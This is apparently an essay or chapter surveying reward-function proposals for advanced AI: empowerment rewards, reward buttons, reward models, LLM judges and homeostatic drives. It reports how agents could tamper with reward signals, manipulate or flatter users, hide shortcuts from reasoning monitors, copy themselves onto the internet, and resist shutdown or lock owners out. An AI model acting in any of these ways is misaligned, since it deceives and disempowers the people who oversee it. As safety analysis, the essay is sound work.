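Cannell's answer is to have the AGI seek other people's empowerment instead of its own. A capable AGI will have a model of the world that includes itself and other people. When considering a plan, a selfish version finds itself in the predicted future and estimates its own empowerment there, while an altruistic version finds the people and estimates theirs. The two could otherwise be identical. Cannell argues that such an AGI wouldn't need a detailed account of human values, because almost anything a person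 might want in the long run is easier to get with more health, knowledge, wealth and freedom.

A developer could try this without knowing how the brain produces sympathy, because people's movements are much easier to observe than their feelings. But Cannell admits it would be hard to tell whether it had worked. A successful version and a failed one would both begin by acquiring resources and improving themselves, so their words and actions would not distinguish them at first. He suggests testing them in simulated worlds, where they might start to behave differently sooner.

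In a small test of this idea that Cannell describes, Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues at Oxford and DeepMind rewarded an assistant for increasing the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. The assistant opened a door for the leader. When it planned far enough ahead, it also moved aside to let the leader through a narrow tunnel to a large reward. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because the leader had fewer choices inside.

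Du and colleagues put a simulated person on a grid, hemmed in by blocks that only an assistant could move. One assistant tried to infer the person's goal. When it knew that the goal was one of two places, it always succeeded. When every space was a possible goal and blocks surrounded the person on all four sides, it succeeded only half the time. In the failures, it put a block on top of the true goal, and the person stood beside the block, giving the assistant no further clues. An assistant rewarded for the person's empowerment always succeeded but was slower. The person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the first assistant had only two goals to consider.

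They then recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander with an AI copilot. The goal of the game is to land a spacecraft, which is difficult. The players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one whose reward included a small empowerment bonus. The second copilot had learned to steady the craft. But when the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because the craft could reach more places from the air than from the ground.

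People also give up options to get what they want. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, note that a family with a new child has fewer vacation options, and that nobody wants an assistant that therefore makes it harder for people to have children. Cannell accepts more of these consequences than most people would. He thinks an AGI with such a reward might well want people to move their minds into computers and reduce the biological population, and that if it served only a few specific people, it might try to end reproduction. When readers objected that an AI would want them to save money and never spend it, he suggested using learned human preferences for the short term and empowerment for the long term, which is why his title says "almost".

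Myers and colleagues also changed the measure. Their "effective empowerment" uses the person's actual behavior instead of the maximum over possible behaviors. Someone in the open who always walks north has 2.32 bits by the original definition but no effective empowerment, because an observer learns nothing new from the action. This version is much easier to estimate. Neural networks learn to predict the future with and without the person's latest action as input, and the assistant's reward is higher the more the action improves the prediction. In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, a simulated person scored 91 with this assistant, 69 with one that acted at random, and 5 with one that used the method of Du and colleagues.

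"Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards" proves that, over long horizons, a person's average reward J is at least (e/β)√ℰ. Here ℰ is the effective empowerment added up over time, β measures how reliably the person picks the better action, and e is about 2.72. The proof assumes that people's goals are spread evenly over all possible states, and that any state can be reached from any other. Real people's goals are not spread evenly, and death and other irreversible changes make some states unreachable.

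Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that helps people write software. Much code is predictable boilerplate, so a person typing it exercises little effective empowerment. They trained the assistant to write the longest continuation that a second model found sufficiently predictable, then stop and leave the next real choice to the person. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred it to a strong alternative. The programmers accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. This is good evidence that an assistant should stop when the person has a decision to make, but weak evidence about how a planning agent with this reward would behave, because the assistant learned from existing programs and never had to work out how to increase anyone's power.

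### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander whom the assistant had no reason to help. They generated 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid with movable boxes and varied the assistant's abilities across them. They compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

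An assistant rewarded for the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on its abilities. In some layouts it blocked the bystander's goal with boxes or with its own body. In others a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant didn't move it because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user. An indifferent agent can therefore harm people just by leaving them in trouble.

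A second assistant, which inferred the user's goal, did more harm when it had more abilities. When the researchers let the assistants freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, the second assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 96% of layouts, and the first in only 27%. Yang and colleagues think the second assistant froze the bystander to stop its movements from interfering. The first assistant's reward was an estimate that assumed the bystander would keep moving at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. The 27% figure might therefore depend on that estimate, and an AGI that predicted people accurately might find freezing them more useful.

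An obvious repair is to reward the assistant for both people's empowerment. In 52% of the 106 layouts where the original reward had harmed the bystander, the combined reward increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. The user, however, reached fewer goals. The researchers weighted the two people equally but say there is no correct answer about whom to favor. Myers and colleagues point out that a developer could easily limit the reward to one chosen person, or change its sign so that the AI would try to weaken a political opponent.

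### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes raised a deeper problem in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026). Corrigibility means roughly that an AI lets people correct it or switch it off, and an ontology is a picture of what exists. He says people tend to imagine that free will has no causes. In this ordinary view, a person is empowered when their free will can accomplish whatever it wants, and manipulated when their action traces back to another person's will instead of their own. But what people want does have causes, including hunger, upbringing, friends and conversations, and an AI could become one of them. If it persuades its supervisor not to want to switch it off, the supervisor can still do everything they want.

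Under the original definition of empowerment, a person whom an AI has brainwashed into always walking north still has 2.32 bits in the open, because the maximum doesn't depend on what they would choose. Effective empowerment would fall to zero, but it would also be zero for someone who freely chose to walk north every day. An AI rewarded for effective empowerment could raise its reward by making people's choices more erratic, if it could influence them. Neither version depends on how a person feels, so someone in constant pain counts as fully empowered if they can still reach the same cells.

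A developer might instead rely on the AGI's own understanding of the word. In a comment on Cannell's essay, Byrnes wrote that he had no idea how someone could spend $1 trillion to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. He expects an AGI's concept of empowerment to be just as vague in unfamiliar situations. He also doesn't think an AGI could learn what manipulation is by protecting itself and then apply the lesson to people. An AGI that wants paperclips will protect that goal, but it doesn't have the problem people have when they don't yet know what they want and care about how they find out.

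Byrnes expects that even if developers made an AGI dislike manipulating people, the dislike would weaken as the AGI learned to predict them, because their decisions would look more and more like the results of circumstances it could arrange. He notes that people who are good at influencing others seldom call it manipulation, as in the title of Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AGI with another goal could likewise shift people's norms a little at a time and think of it as helpful advice. He doesn't think the AGI could avoid caring what people end up believing, because an AI that doesn't care whether its listeners understand would be bad at explaining anything new to them.

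Several readers thought he was too pessimistic. One argued that although the boundary is blurred, many cases are clear, and people could judge the rest themselves if the AI reliably told them about anything they might consider manipulation. That might work if the AI is honest and already wants to follow instructions, but a reward for empowerment doesn't supply either trait.

Cannell replied that every approach to making AI safe must deal with the fact that human desires can be changed. He also conceded that empowering people doesn't rule out manipulating them, and that an AI with his reward might find manipulation the best way to increase their long-term potential. He compared this with the way parents treat their children.

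## Human approval and the models that stand in for it

The rewards described so far don't depend on what people think of the agent's work. Builders who had watched an agent trap a bystander behind a box might reward it only when a person approved of what it did. This human-feedback signal could come from a supervisor pressing a button, a model that has learned to predict people's preferences, measurements of a user's satisfaction, or a language model that grades the agent's conduct. Companies already train language models with signals like these, so a builder of brain-like AGI wouldn't have to invent much.

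### A button on the wall

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes describes an AGI whose reward function gives reward when a physical button is pressed. The programmers press the button a few times while the AGI watches through a camera. Then they offer to press it again if the AGI does something for them, such as writing a working app. The AGI openly works for button presses, as an addict might work for the only person who knows how to make the drug.

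The button press comes immediately before the reward, so the AGI quickly learns to value it. With a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, three presses raise the value of seeing the button pressed from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Byrnes doesn't expect a brain-like AGI to need anything like the millions of rewards that AlphaZero needs to get good at Go. After one delicious meal at a restaurant, a person can plan how to get back there, including which bus to take during road construction.

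The AGI should already understand the world before the first button press, perhaps from videos it has seen in a closed environment. The programmers must either make any other rewards, such as a curiosity bonus, much weaker than the button's reward, or turn them off and reset V to zero. They also have to keep their promises, because the AGI won't work for people it doesn't expect to press the button.

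One reader doubted that the wish for button presses would last, since human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes replied that addicts feel this way because many other drives compete with the drug, and his AGI would have none.

Suppose the programmer puts $100,000 in a bank account and promises the AGI to press the button a year after withdrawing $1 billion from the account. During that year, lawyers and accountants will look for crimes. Byrnes thinks offers like this could get a huge amount of useful work from an AGI that couldn't yet steal the button or brainwash its owner. He admits that an AGI able to earn $1 billion by itself could probably do those things too.

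The year of auditing also requires a patient agent. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999 per day, a button press one year away keeps 69% of its value, but with γ = 0.9 it keeps almost none. An agent patient enough to behave through a year of audits is also patient enough to spend a year planning to take control of the button.

Byrnes calls this a terrible plan and describes it because he expects people to try it. He thinks a sufficiently capable AGI would seize the reward button and probably want to wipe out most or all people, so that nobody could interfere. He is less sure what would come next. The AGI might force the survivors to press the button, drug them until they enjoyed pressing it, or build a robot to press it. That depends on how its value function, V, generalizes to new situations.

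The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more elaborate version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Byrnes quotes. Bostrom's AI would value secret sequences of numbers that its operators create beforehand and can quickly destroy. The first sequence gives the AI 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, and the second gives it 99% of what remains. After two, only 0.01% is left, so the AI would have little reason to risk losing the next one in a long campaign to get more. Bostrom saw that the AI might not trust its operators to keep rewarding it, and that the operators would have to recognize which results were good for them. Byrnes thinks the scheme is only marginally better than a button on a wall, and he notes that researchers no longer expect to be able to give an AI a goal as exact as Bostrom's.

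Programmers could hide the button instead. Each time the AGI sent an email, they would pause the AGI, read the email, assign a score and restart it with the reward already delivered. The AGI would never see anyone press a button, so V would assign high value to sending good emails, and the AGI would come to find sending them satisfying in itself. Similarly, Turner's robot wants trash in cans because it doesn't know about the trainer's button. Byrnes still expects the AGI to want a copy of itself gaining power on the internet, because such a copy would help with almost anything it had learned to want.

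### Taking control of the signal

Seizing the button is an example of reward tampering, which means changing the process that produces the reward instead of doing what the process is supposed to measure. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a general argument about reward tampering in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a magic box that displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

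The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well. Its reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. It can test this by holding a card marked "1" in front of the camera. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent loses at most one step's reward by running the test, and the discount factor γ is 0.999 per step. If the camera hypothesis is right, the card brings an extra 0.4 on every step, for a discounted total of about 400. If it's wrong, the agent loses at most 0.6. The test is worth running if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 0.15%.

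After the test succeeds, the state of the world that the box measures no longer matters to the agent, except where people or accidents might move the card. Cohen and his coauthors argue that the agent would then spend whatever resources it could get on protecting the signal, and so come into conflict with people who needed the same resources. They assume that the agent can form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person can, and that it has no strong bias toward the hypothesis its designers prefer.

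This is a theoretical argument about an agent that tries to learn about its reward and maximize it. An agent that plans with V might never run the test if V had come to assign a high value to a high number on the box and a low value to covering the camera. But covering the camera once by accident could change that, as one profitable fraud could for the trading agent.

An agent trained on human ratings could tamper with them in several ways. A thought experiment on the blog Cold Takes concerns Alex, an AI that an imaginary company called Magma trains on human evaluators' scores. If Alex had access to the evaluators' software, it might edit the code so that "thumbs down" was recorded as "thumbs up". It might also send contractors a message disguised as a routine attention check that told them to enter "thumbs up", or bribe a Magma employee with ideas good enough to earn the employee a promotion.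 The writer is unsure whether or how often Alex would do such things.

### Predicting what people prefer

Nobody can press a button for everything a fast learner does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a second network to stand in for the person. A person watched pairs of short video clips of the agent and chose the better one. The network, called a reward model, learned a score R for each clip, such that

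probability that the person prefers A to B = 1/(1 + e^(R(B) − R(A))).

If clip A scores 2 points more than clip B, the model predicts that the person will choose A 88% of the time. The agent then learns from R while the person keeps comparing a small share of the new clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way without anyone having to define a backflip. It needed about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

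A reward model is therefore attractive for goals that people can recognize but can't define, perhaps including kindness. But people can judge only what they see. In the same line of work, researchers tried to train a robot hand to grasp an object, and it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it. This required no intent to deceive, because training only strengthened the movements that people rated well.

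The reward model adds errors of its own. Byrnes argues that an agent able to fool a human observer can also fool a model that learned from that observer's choices. Such models are known to give strange scores to unfamiliar inputs, and a capable agent will find those inputs because they earn high reward. Programmers could penalize anything unfamiliar, but he thinks this would also block the new ideas they wanted from an AGI.

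### Silver and Sutton's plan

David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton did much to develop the method behind the prediction error δ. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object to human ratings for a different reason. An expert who judges a health assistant's advice before anyone has tried it can't reward a better strategy than the expert would have thought of. Silver and Sutton therefore want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of the agent's actions. For example, a report of how a cake tasted, from someone who ate it, measures the recipe better than an expert's opinion does. They list dozens of other possible signals, including profit, exam results, likes, pain and energy consumption.

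Silver and Sutton propose combining many signals, because a single signal would produce an agent with one fixed purpose. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs a single reward. If the user asks for help with fitness, the network might use heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. Optimization happens at two levels, with the measured signals training the agent and the user's reports of satisfaction training the reward network. Silver and Sutton say that a small amount of human data could then support a large amount of learning.

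Their safety argument depends on the upper level. If an agent started to make too many paperclips, people would show concern, and the reward function would change before the agent had used up the Earth's resources. They compare this with people who set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system. They concede that long-running independent agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also hope that any AI that tries to improve itself will be slowed down by the need for physical experiments, such as drug trials, which take time.

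Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with Silver and Sutton that future AI will learn mainly from experience, but thinks their reward plan would produce something like a human sociopath. If the reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and steps, the agent could raise it by threatening to kill the user unless they exercise and by preventing them from turning it off. If a wearable tracker counts the steps, the agent could attach it to a paint shaker and record about 259,000 steps a day at three shakes a second. An agent with five years to improve someone's Spanish could send out copies of itself to earn or steal money, in case money turned out to be useful, and could bribe the examiner.

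Adding more signals makes crude cheating harder, since a tracker on a paint shaker reports no pulse. But Byrnes expects a capable agent to find something that satisfies whatever combination the network chooses. If the user's feedback counts too, the agent can force the user to give good feedback. If signs of distress count, it can change people so that they show fewer of them. (Rewards that depend on smiles have this problem as well.)

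He also considers the two-level scheme itself, which he takes to mean that the network chooses weights for, say, 100 signals, guided by a user who presses "good" or "bad". He argues that if every possible set of weights produces a dangerous agent, it doesn't matter how cleverly the system chooses among them, and he calls the options a "100-dimensional snake pit". He gives examples to support the claim that every choice is dangerous but doesn't prove it. The claim is false for weak agents, since a fitness assistant that can only send messages can do little harm beyond nagging its user. It is more convincing for a powerful long-range planner, because the signals on Silver and Sutton's list reflect people's welfare only through what somebody measures.

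Correcting the reward later is routine in reinforcement learning. Developers train an agent, watch what it does, turn it off if it does the wrong thing, and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to work well, and to make a lot of money, until an agent can plan around it. An agent that expects its programmers to change its reward will prepare for the change, perhaps by hiding what it wants, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. By then, earlier corrections will mostly have removed the misbehavior that was easy to see.

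Silver has said on DeepMind's podcast that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research. Sutton suggested in a talk that people may be projecting their fear of outsiders onto machines that don't exist yet. Byrnes answers that Silver and Sutton reason confidently about such machines in their chapter, and that the same kind of reasoning should apply to the machines' motives.

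A reader of Byrnes's essay suggested that developers might have to solve specification gaming anyway to build very capable agents, so they would already have the solution when they needed it. Byrnes agreed that companies would learn to stop flagrant lying and cheating, because they can see it and penalize it, but he is worried about lying and cheating that they can't see.

### A judge that reads the rules

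Silver and Sutton leave open what kind of network should turn an agent's behavior into a reward. In 2026 a language model is an obvious candidate, partly because there could be so many actions to judge. If a thousand copies of an AGI each took one action per minute, they would take 1.44 million actions a day. A person who judges one action per minute for eight hours gets through 480, so judging them all would take 3,000 people. A language model can do the same work for the price of the computing power.

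A language model can also follow instructions in ordinary words. Byrnes often points out that builders have to write a reward function in code and that nobody knows the code for "support human well-being". With a language model, the code can be a single call that sends it a description of what the agent did and a list of rules, such as "do not mislead the customer", and requests a score from 0 to 10. Developers can change a rule by editing a sentence.

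Using a language model as the judge appeals to builders who don't know how the brain produces sympathy, mainly because the model has already learned from human text what people mean by kindness, fairness and betrayal. It can, for example, tell a considerate letter from a cruel one.

The agent receives only a number from the judge, so it doesn't directly acquire the judge's understanding. Byrnes imagines watching a man named Ahmed stand in a queue and get ice cream. A person with no social drives learns that the queue leads to ice cream, and will join it only if they already want some. Most people also feel slightly inclined to copy Ahmed, especially if they admire him. A brain-like AGI without social drives would likewise learn only facts from its judge. It would become very good at predicting which letters the judge considers kind, but that wouldn't make it care about the person who receives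 them.

The judge's score also depends on the information it receives. If the agent describes its own conduct, the judge is grading an account whose author benefits from a high score. Some judges are easy to fool. Yulai Zhao and colleagues found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that several grading models often marked an answer correct when it consisted only of a colon or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:". They then trained a judge that resisted nearly all of these tricks. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew about these tricks, and a capable agent would look for others.

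### "Don't get caught"

The button, the reward model, the satisfaction measure and the usual kind of language-model judge all respond to what an agent does and to the state of the world, which makes them behaviorist in Byrnes's sense. He argues that a capable agent trained on any such reward learns to avoid getting caught, because an undetected lie earns at least as much reward as the truth.

Suppose honest work pays 100. Cheating pays 1,000 if nobody notices and costs 5,000 if somebody does. If the probability of detection is p, the expected reward for cheating is

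1,000(1 − p) − 5,000p = 1,000 − 6,000p.

When the chance of detection is 20%, cheating is worth −200, and the agent does better by being honest. At 2%, cheating is worth 880, almost nine times as much as honest work. Cheating is worth more than honest work whenever the chance of detection is below 15%.

Supervisors could increase the penalty for cheating. At 2% detection, it would have to be 44,000 to make cheating no better than honest work. But if supervisors also wrongly accuse an honest agent 1% of the time, that penalty reduces the value of honest work to −341, while cheating is still worth 100. Honest work becomes better than cheating only when the penalty exceeds 88,100. By then both have negative value, so the agent does best by refusing to work.

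Average detection rates can be misleading too. Suppose supervisors catch 20% of cheating overall, but 38% on the half of jobs they watch closely and 2% on the rest. An agent that never cheats earns 100 per job, and one that always cheats averages −200. An agent that cheats only on the poorly watched jobs averages 880 on those and earns 100 on the others, or 490 per job overall. The reward therefore favors an agent that can tell which jobs are closely watched.

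Punishing an AGI for misbehaving might only make it better at telling when it will be caught. Byrnes compares an agent that gets caught to a person who buys a bad scone. The person concludes that this scone was bad, but still likes good scones and tries harder to pick one next time. Byrnes has the same doubt about test scenarios that tempt an AI to misbehave. He fears an AGI that seems obedient in the laboratory but would love to send a copy of itself onto the internet if it could do so undetected. The copy would be a "friend on the outside" that could pay for more computing power, hire ghostwriters for a scientific paper or blackmail the staff, so it would be useful whatever the reward measured. Byrnes concedes that this argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning doesn't usually find the best possible strategy.

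Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, applies the same kind of analysis to how companies now train language-model agents, motivated by the attack on Hugging Face. When breaking a safety rule brings more expected reward than keeping it, training favors treating the rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what its writers wanted. More training can then reduce safety by making the agent better at evading the monitor. In the example above, if an agent's growing skill cut its detection rate from 20% to 2%, cheating would begin to earn more expected reward than honesty. Baum also argues that separate training in good behavior may not help, since an agent that can recognize this training may learn to follow the rules only during it.

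Agents sometimes break rules that they know. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave language-model agents office-style tasks with written rules and recorded 1,016 cases of one kind of persistent violation. In 99.1% of them, the rule had appeared in a tool's output. In a smaller sample examined closely, the agent had written the rule in its own reasoning in 87 of 98 cases. Agents most often justified the violation by citing the user's goal. One agent noted that a procedure was only for re-sending payments that a bank had returned, and then used it anyway. These cases show that understanding a rule isn't enough to make an agent follow it, though they don't show that the agents were trying to avoid detection.

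### The case for simple honesty

The opposing view is that "don't cheat" is easier to learn than "don't cheat unless nobody will find out". Learning algorithms tend to prefer a simple pattern that fits most of their experience, and "don't cheat" is such a pattern if supervisors are fairly competent.

An agent can learn to value something that is rewarded only some of the time. In a dialogue Byrnes wrote with himself, the optimist points out that people keep checking their phones to see whether anyone liked a joke, although most checks bring nothing. An agent whose honest acts were usually rewarded could come to value honesty in the same way, and a few mistakes by its supervisors wouldn't undo that. It might then avoid situations that would teach it not to value honesty.

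The pessimist won the dialogue, mainly by arguing that an agent can avoid an action more easily than a thought. Suppose the agent gets a reward for saying things it believes. Sooner or later it will say something it is only 95% sure of and get the same reward, and then it will try 90%. The reward depends on the words, so the agent can keep earning it even as its reasons for saying them change. Byrnes adds that learned value functions can already handle exceptions. A game-playing program can learn that Pac-Man should avoid ghosts except when they turn blue, so an AGI could surely learn that breaking a rule is bad except when nobody will know. He thinks an agent favors the simpler pattern only when experience doesn't settle the matter, and an agent that has broken a rule without being caught has already experienced the exception.

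In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly. The users were themselves language models, so the result is better evidence of how finely a model can adapt its behavior than of how easily real people can be manipulated.

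Simplicity probably helps less when the agent can easily recognize an exception. If the agent saw no pattern in which cheating goes undetected, the exception would be too complicated to learn. A brain-like AGI that understood its supervisors could recognize an exception immediately, because it would grasp "nobody will find out" as a single idea.

*RLVP* (2026) describes agents that had high task success and almost no violations after their developers penalized specific actions that a program could check. The penalty worked only when it accompanied a reward for finishing the task, punished things the agent did rather than things it failed to do, and concerned actions the agent couldn't disguise. With a penalty alone, the agents stopped acting and never completed a task. The low violation rate agrees with the arithmetic, since a check that can't be fooled sets p at 100%. Such penalties can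 suit rules like "don't delete this folder", but a program can't check "don't mislead the customer" in the same way.

### From flattery to manipulation

Even if nobody seized a button or broke a written rule, an agent's behavior would depend on the timing of the approval it sought. Suppose a user shows the agent a weak business plan. Honest criticism stings, so the user rates it 3 today, but 9 a year later, when they are glad to have dropped the plan. Praise gets 8 today and 2 a year later, after the business has failed. An agent that wants immediate approval will praise the plan.

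Rewarding the agent for the rating a year later seems to fix this, and if these were the only two options it would. But the agent now has a year in which to affect the rating. It could praise the plan today, then keep the user from hearing bad news, blame a competitor for the failure and encourage the user to feel that nobody else believed in them. That might earn 8 today and 10 a year later. So waiting for the user's considered opinion gives the agent a reason to shape that opinion, and the more skillful the agent is, the better this works. Manipulation also pays better than flattery because a user who has changed their mind will keep giving high ratings without further effort. (Shortening the agent's horizon would weaken this motive, at a cost in long-range planning.)

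In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five AI assistants and found that all of them flattered users. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often gave up correct answers when the user questioned them. In the human comparisons that companies use to train reward models, people were more likely to prefer a response that agreed with the user's views, so the preference for flattery was at least partly in the data.

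In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model days after releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

Training on approval can also make a model better at convincing people that wrong answers are right. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to check a model's answers. Training on human approval (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback) made the answers more persuasive but not more correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 on programming problems. The model had learned to invent supporting evidence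 and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people were likely to run.

Nobody asked for this deception. The raters did their best, but training strengthened whatever they failed to notice. This result is the clearest experimental support here for Byrnes's claim about undetected errors, though he expects approval training to do much less damage to language models than to a brain-like AGI, because language models get most of their character from imitation.

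Evidence for the second half of the argument is much weaker. Williams and colleagues observed manipulation in short conversations with simulated users. No experiment has given an agent a year to try to manipulate a real supervisor, and such an experiment would be hard to justify.

### A penalty on written reasoning

If a behaviorist reward fails because it can't distinguish an honest agent from a careful liar, a developer might look at the agent's thoughts instead. This is tempting with today's language models because they write out much of their reasoning before they act, so a judge could read it and penalize any plan to cheat.

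Google obtained an unusually direct test of the idea by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

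If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, the model took 126 for every 100 it had taken before on the same amount of work. The number it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46, so a person reading the reasoning to catch cheating would have missed about four times as many. In a comparable run, after the developers had hidden the reasoning from the reward function, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them.

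It was one small run, and the 26% figure counts suspicious features rather than proven hacks, but the result goes in the direction the detection example predicts. Training penalized the model for describing its cheating but still rewarded the cheating, so the easiest change was to leave out the description. Training can have this effect even if the model doesn't intend to hide anything. Cheng also notes that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is exceptionally good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist.

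A brain-like AGI might not write its thoughts down, in which case developers would have to read them from its network's activity. Byrnes thinks human social drives do something like this, and he hopes a reward based on an agent's thoughts could escape his pessimistic argument. A reader pointed out that the argument might still apply, since an AGI that understood itself could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity as well as the outward ones. Byrnes partly agreed. He said the argument holds for at least some rewards that depend on an agent's thoughts, including the curiosity bonus, and that he still had to work out whether and how it fails for others.

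## Bodily drives and hand-made substitutes for social drives

Builders who distrust human ratings could base the reward function on animal drives instead. A rat finds food rewarding when it is hungry, without a person supplying the reward. Programmers can write a rough version of hunger using a battery gauge, or of pain using a pressure sensor, without any neuroscience. They can also write a rough version of sympathy by rewarding a machine for things that usually go with human happiness, such as smiles.

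### A reward for getting back to normal

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, worked out how hunger could fit into reinforcement learning. Homeostasis is a body's regulation of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar, which it keeps near a target called the set point. They define an agent's drive, D, as its distance from the set point, and its reward as the amount by which an event reduces that distance:

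r = D(before) − D(after).

A robot's battery level might have a set point of 100, though the battery can hold more. At 80, the robot's drive is 20. Charging by 10 cuts the drive to 10, so the reward is +10. At 100, charging by 10 takes the level to 110, and the reward is −10. At 95, charging by 10 moves the level from 5 below the set point to 5 above it, so the reward is 0. A reward of 1 per unit of charge would be +10 in all three cases.

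An agent with that simpler reward could drain its battery on purpose and gain reward by refilling it. With the homeostatic reward, draining the battery from 100 to 80 gives a reward of −20, and refilling it gives +20. If the refill comes one step later and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the total discounted reward is −2. More generally, Keramati and Gutkin proved that if an agent discounts the future at all, the behavior that earns the most reward also keeps its body closest to the set point over time. With γ = 1, the agent would have no reason to correct a shortage quickly, since correcting it later would give the same total reward.

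Real animals have several needs and value food more when they are hungrier. To match this, Keramati and Gutkin use a curved drive,

D = (Σ |h\*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m),

where hᵢ is the current level of need i and h\*ᵢ is its set point. With n = 4 and m = 2, charging from 80 to 90 earns 300, and charging from 50 to 60 earns 900. If the robot is also 30 units too hot, charging from 80 to 90 earns only about 79, because the overheating dominates. This fits animals, which value food less when another need is pressing. But if a builder made a person's comfort one of the robot's needs, the robot would give that comfort much less weight whenever its battery ran low.

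Developers have begun to invent needs that no animal has in quite this form. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) gives an agent an internal quantity called stress, with a set point, and speeds up the agent's learning when stress rises too high.

### Having enough and keeping it

Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, argues that an agent with a bounded goal has less reason to take extreme measures, because too much of something can harm the need it serves, as too much food does. A robot with a full battery gains nothing from more charge, whereas the bank-balance agent gains as much from its hundredth million as from its first.

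The robot can still gain by making its supply more certain. Suppose it would lose 100 units of reward if it lost power for good, and its only generator has a 2% chance of failing this year, for an expected loss of 2. A second, independent generator would cut the expected loss to 0.04, a gain of 1.96. A third would cut it to 0.0008, a gain of only 0.04, so if generators take any effort to get, the robot will soon stop collecting them. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that its owners will unplug it. Extra generators don't help if the owners can disconnect those too. Locking the owners out would save an expected 5, more than twice the gain from the second generator.

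A robot with a drive to keep its battery charged could start guarding its charger while the battery was still full, if it acted on the shortages it predicted. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, because the animals had learned to warm up in advance. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent built on their model also learned to warm up before the predicted drop.

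Whether the robot would resist being switched off depends on details that its programmer might not think about. At the set point, it has no more homeostatic reward to gain, so it would lose nothing if a shutdown simply ended its rewards. (Krakovna and Kramar's proof that most learned goals favor avoiding shutdown assumes that no reward is negative, so it doesn't cover this robot.) But if the value function V rates being off as similar to having a flat battery, the robot will avoid shutdown. It will also avoid shutdown if the programmer wrote hunger as a steady reward for having a full battery, because, like the trading agent, it would then lose future reward by being switched off. Either formula would seem to a programmer like a sensible way to make a robot keep itself charged.

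### Testing bounded goals

Pihlakas tested whether agents trained with standard methods can learn to stop when they have enough. In a small grid world, agents gathered food for 400 steps. When more food was always better, agents trained with DQN, a common method that learns the value of each action, scored about 19.9, the same as a program with hand-written rules. In another version, agents lost points for being either too hungry or too full. The hand-written rules could meet this bounded goal, scoring 8.2, but the DQN agents failed to learn it and scored about −91, no better than an agent that moved at random. The scores don't show whether the DQN agents ate too much or too little.

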